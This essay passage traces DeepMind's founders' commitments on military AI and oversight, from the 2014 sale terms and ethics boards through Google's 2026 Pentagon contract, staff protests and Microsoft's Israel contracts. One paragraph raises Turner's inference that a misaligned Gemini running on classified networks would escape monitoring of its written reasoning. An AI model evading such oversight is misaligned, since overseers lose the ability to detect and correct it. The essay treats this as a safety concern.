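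Mizroch wrote in his June 2015 report for the *Wall Street Journal*, which the website Madan reposted, that the military condition barred Google from letting anyone use DeepMind's AI work for military or intelligence purposes. He did not quote the contract or say who had told him about it.

Neither company has published the text, but a term like this very probably existed. An interviewer later told Hassabis that he had signed a contract keeping DeepMind's technology out of military use, and Hassabis defended Google's later military sales without disputing that premise. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over those sales, reprints the exchange in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He describes the promise as covering "military or weapons purposes", whereas Mizroch had written "military or intelligence". A system that analyses intercepted phone calls would fall under Mizroch's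 wording but might not fall under Turner's.

Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell how long the ban lasts or what counts as DeepMind's work. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and the combined group builds Gemini. Google could argue that Gemini is not the technology the founders were selling in 2014. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because Google owned DeepMind after the sale and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its owner. The founders and investors may have kept a right to enforce the terms, but none has publicly tried.

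### The ethics board

In June 2015 Suleyman would not tell Mizroch who sat on the board, how Google chose them or what powers they had. "We will make it public in due course," he said. Mizroch asked why Google was keeping the membership secret when so many people wanted openness. Suleyman replied that he completely agreed and had said the same to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, but that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". Google had been more open a year earlier, when it appointed a panel on the European "right to be forgotten" with named members and public meetings, although two Google executives led it.

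Eighteen months later the board members' names were still secret. Nature World News (2016) reported that Suleyman had wanted to publish them, and that he had argued at TechCrunch Disrupt that DeepMind needed a board to oversee its work internally. The *New York Times* later reported that the board had first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It does not seem to have met again. Four months after that meeting, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

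The board may have had more formal power. *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of *The Economist*, reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. The agreement would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. If so, the board might have had little to do until AGI was close. This fits Suleyman's 2017 statement that the secret board dealt with AGI, a problem he said was 10 to 30 years away. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports the remark alongside the launch of a separate DeepMind unit for research on ethics and society.

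Suleyman's remark seems inconsistent with his call in London for more attention to present ethical problems. The strongest oversight that he and his co-founders obtained from Google was for AGI, and it did not protect the patients whose medical records DeepMind was using that year.

### Reviewers for the health work

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them for Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's kidneys may be failing. *New Scientist* exposed the scale of the arrangement in 2016, and Britain's data protection regulator investigated. In July 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because the trust had not properly told patients that DeepMind would use their records to test the app.

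The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind. But Suleyman accepted some of the blame. In a statement with Dominic King, a surgeon who ran the clinical side of the work, he admitted that DeepMind had underestimated how complicated the health service and its patient data rules were.

DeepMind had by then appointed nine outside reviewers for its health business. The company named them when it announced the panel in 2016, a year after Suleyman had refused to name anyone on the ethics board. The reviewers could question staff, commission their own checks and publish a yearly report, but they could not order DeepMind to do anything. In 2018 they pressed the company to explain how it meant to make money from health care and how independent it was of Google's parent, Alphabet.

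That November, DeepMind announced that Google would take over Streams. MIT Technology Review pointed out that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share patient data with its parent company, and that this commitment now looked weaker. DeepMind said that hospitals would still control the data, but that a panel designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. By April 2019 Google had disbanded the panel after disagreements, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. That month Google also cancelled a new company-wide council on AI ethics, about a week after announcing it, when employees objected to one of its members.

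The health panel was the most useful of the bodies Suleyman backed, because it had named members, access to the company and the right to criticise it in public. But it depended on the company it was reviewing, and it ended when the company reorganised. Suleyman went on leave in August 2019. At the time, Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, attributed this to controversy over some of the projects he had led. The press reported the accusations of bullying later.

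### The Partnership on AI and the bid for independence

Suleyman also helped found the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2016) listed the Partnership's aims as public understanding and best practice on difficult ethical questions. The Partnership could publish advice, but it had no authority to inspect members or punish them for ignoring that advice. A year later, Quartz judged that big technology companies' displays of commitment to ethics, including the Partnership, had produced little of value. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how its member companies behaved. The Partnership outlasted the other bodies, perhaps because it required little of the companies that funded it.

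The founders' most ambitious idea was to take DeepMind partly out of Google's control. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman described a plan for a "global interest company", with independent trustees alongside the directors who ran the business. The trustees would have had a duty to the public as well as to the owner. Talks went on for years, and in 2021 Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended them (techyes, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*). Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and was covering its large losses, so it had an obvious reason to refuse.

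In a passage that Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind, Hassabis describes what he learned from the failure. He says he would expect such a board to fail "when it came to the crunch", and he doubts that anyone can set clear limits years in advance. He therefore decided to build trust with Google's managers and have a say when a safety problem arose. He thought Suleyman might have matured in the same way.

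Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure as a board at critical moments, usually in private and with company shares and friendships to protect. His argument is stronger. Hassabis's point about boards is reasonable given how these boards turned out, but it supports giving a board more power and openness, and the founders never got to test a board that had both.

### Signatures against autonomous weapons

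Almost all the evidence of Suleyman's early position on autonomous weapons comes from documents that he signed but other people wrote. In reports of his talks in 2015 and 2016, his only argument about weapons that choose their own targets is the comparison with nuclear weapons that he made in London.

In August 2017 he and Hassabis signed a letter to the United Nations from the founders of robotics and AI companies. The organiser was Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who had released an open letter against an AI arms race two years earlier. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, reports that founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries signed. They released it on the day UN talks on autonomous weapons should have begun, but the UN had postponed the talks because a few countries had not paid their fees.

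*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), published in full by Stop Killer Robots, is milder than that headline. The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and implored governments to find a way to protect people from it, but they did not use the word "ban" or promise to do anything themselves. Suleyman's name appears twice in the list of signatories, and Legg's does not appear. Legg's absence is weak evidence of his views, since two DeepMind founders were already on the list.

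The most important document, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, came a year later. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed it as individuals, and Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. The signatories agreed that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. They called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, because there were none, promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge on 18 July.

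Unlike Legg's forecasts and Suleyman's remarks about tractors, the pledge is a promise. It has no end date and applies to each signatory wherever he works. But it covers only weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", so a signatory could still work on military logistics, surveillance or software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. It also sets no minimum standard for human control, even though an officer who approves a target every few seconds is hardly exercising judgement. Google did not sign as a company, but some of its senior staff did, including Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research.

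### Google's weapons ban and its removal

Google had made its own commitment a month earlier, under pressure from its staff. It had been helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and Google let the contract expire. Fortune (2026) says the revolt made the company wary of American defence projects for years.

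In June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The weapons ban was wider than the DeepMind pledge because it also covered weapons under human control. But Google had written the ban alone and could remove it without anyone else's agreement.

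Google still sold cloud computing and AI to governments. Under Project Nimbus, it supplied Israel, including the country's military, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers asked Google to drop its military contracts, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* (2024). They feared the contracts broke the company's own rules.

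On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with new ones that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He later said that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that working with governments also opened the way to work in health care and banking. In the interview that Turner reprints, he insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

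Hassabis was right that Google had a test of that kind in 2018, but wrong that nothing had changed. The 2018 principles also had a separate list of banned applications, meant to settle some cases in advance so that nobody could argue them away later. Under those principles, a manager could not have built a weapon even if he thought it would do more good than harm, but the 2025 principles allow this.

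### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google at first showed some restraint. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for building voice-controlled drone swarms. It said it lacked the resources, but The Next Web cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

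On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the request, along with staff from DeepMind. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

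Google and the government agreed that nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and legal experts told reporters that the safeguards are not legally binding. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which had kept full control of its safety systems in its own contract.

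There is a serious argument for working with the military. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use force. If every developer with scruples withdrew, armies would still buy from the rest. For example, Palantir took over Maven when Google left, and The Next Web puts Palantir's investment in the project at $13 billion. Legg had reasoned similarly about AGI when he wanted careful people to build the first one.

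In both cases the argument depends on the careful party keeping some control. A careful supplier that cannot refuse a use, and may never hear about it, makes that use no safer than a careless supplier would. Allowing only legal uses is also a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology. Turner points out that American surveillance law predates AI that can build a profile of every citizen from data the government already holds.

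Turner had tried to find a compromise. In March he drafted 25 pages of contract terms that would have allowed missile defence and most logistics but required human control over each attack on people. A seven-person review body would have advised Google's chief scientist, and managers who overruled it would have had to disclose this to AI staff once a year. By his account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy officials assess the draft, and they never did. Turner acknowledges that readers have only his word for these private exchanges. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google could then have walked away, as Anthropic had.

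The contract also affects the safety work that Legg leads. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on its own sealed computers, where Google's staff could not read the model's written reasoning. Unless the military trains people to read it, a misaligned model would face less supervision there than in an ordinary office. This set-up is Turner's inference and is unconfirmed, but it is hard to see how a classified network could work otherwise.

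### The protests at Google DeepMind

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the contract to employees the next day (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

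Staff at DeepMind's British offices responded by trying to form a union, which Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. Others left. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a Google director's resignation in June, and Turner published his essay in July. The engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several more DeepMind employees who had left or were about to leave.

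On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in *WIRED*, says that about 1,000 employees would qualify. A union official complained that managers had treated earlier talks as "box-ticking". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Even if the unions won, staff would have limited power over which customers the company serves, because compulsory recognition in Britain obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

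Hassabis and Walker have defended military work in public. Legg does not appear to have commented on the contract. He may have argued against it in private. Turner writes that an unnamed senior person worked hard to stop the deal.

### Microsoft's military customers

Microsoft had already argued publicly for defence work when Suleyman joined. In October 2018, while Google was withdrawing from Maven, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the American military should have access to the country's best technology, including Microsoft's. He offered to let employees who objected move to other projects. When staff protested a few months later against a contract to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets, Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies to protect people's freedoms.

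Israel's military was also a Microsoft customer. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it used AI to help select targets. On 4 April, Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted Suleyman while he was presenting new Copilot features at the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration. She called him a war profiteer and accused Microsoft of powering a genocide in Gaza.

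"Thank you for your protest, I hear you," Suleyman said. He repeated that he had heard her and continued the presentation after she left. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad within days. His reply was polite but did not address the accusation, and he does not seem to have given a fuller public answer since. He had no evident authority over the contracts, because he ran Microsoft's consumer AI division and other executives sold cloud services to governments. Still, he was a natural person to ask because he had helped negotiate a ban on military use as part of the sale of his own company.

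In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Smith ordered a new review. On 25 September he announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Other contracts with Israel continued.

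Microsoft enforced its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and could do so because it had kept the right to withdraw a service. In its Pentagon contract, Google gave up any veto over lawful government decisions. But Microsoft's own checks had missed the problem in May, and journalists with leaked documents had to expose it.

In 2026 Microsoft filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, which Google declined to do, according to Turner. But Microsoft was also among the eight companies in the May agreements. A senior Pentagon official said that all eight supported the armed services "for all lawful use cases".

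### Whom the promises bound

| Commitment | Who was bound | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of sale, 2014 | Google | Google now sells AI to armed forces. Whether this is a breach depends on an unpublished text. |
| Letter to the UN, 2017 | Nobody | The signatories asked governments to act. |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Google | Google removed the ban on weapons in 2025. |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | DeepMind, and each founder personally | The names are still on the list. |

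Google reversed its policy in 2025 and announced the change openly. The 2014 terms are a more serious matter, because the founders sold their company partly in return for them. If the ban in those terms was permanent and covers Gemini, Google has broken it. If the ban lapsed or the parties agreed to change it, the founders owe the public an explanation, because people had heard about it for years and nobody announced its end.

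The pledge is the only one of the four that Legg and Suleyman made in their own names. Turner argues that Legg and the other signatories who stayed at Google are breaking it, because their company is building the best AI it can for a military that wants autonomous weapons and has given up the right to say no. The obvious defence is that selling a general-purpose model without a binding ban is different from supporting a weapon. Turner replies that choosing not to see how the model is used does not remove responsibility.

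There is no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini in a weapon that attacks without human control, so it would be wrong to say that Legg has broken the pledge. But he can no longer know whether he is keeping it. Turner thinks an honest signatory should explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, withdraw from it, or resign. Asking for an explanation is reasonable, and giving one would be much easier for Legg than resigning. He could say, for example, which uses he thinks the pledge forbids and how Google would find out about them.

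The same question applies to Suleyman, although Turner does not ask it. Suleyman signed the same statement, and his employer, Microsoft, is on the same list of Pentagon suppliers. After moving there, he no longer had any duty to defend DeepMind's terms of sale, but he was still bound by a promise he had made as an individual.
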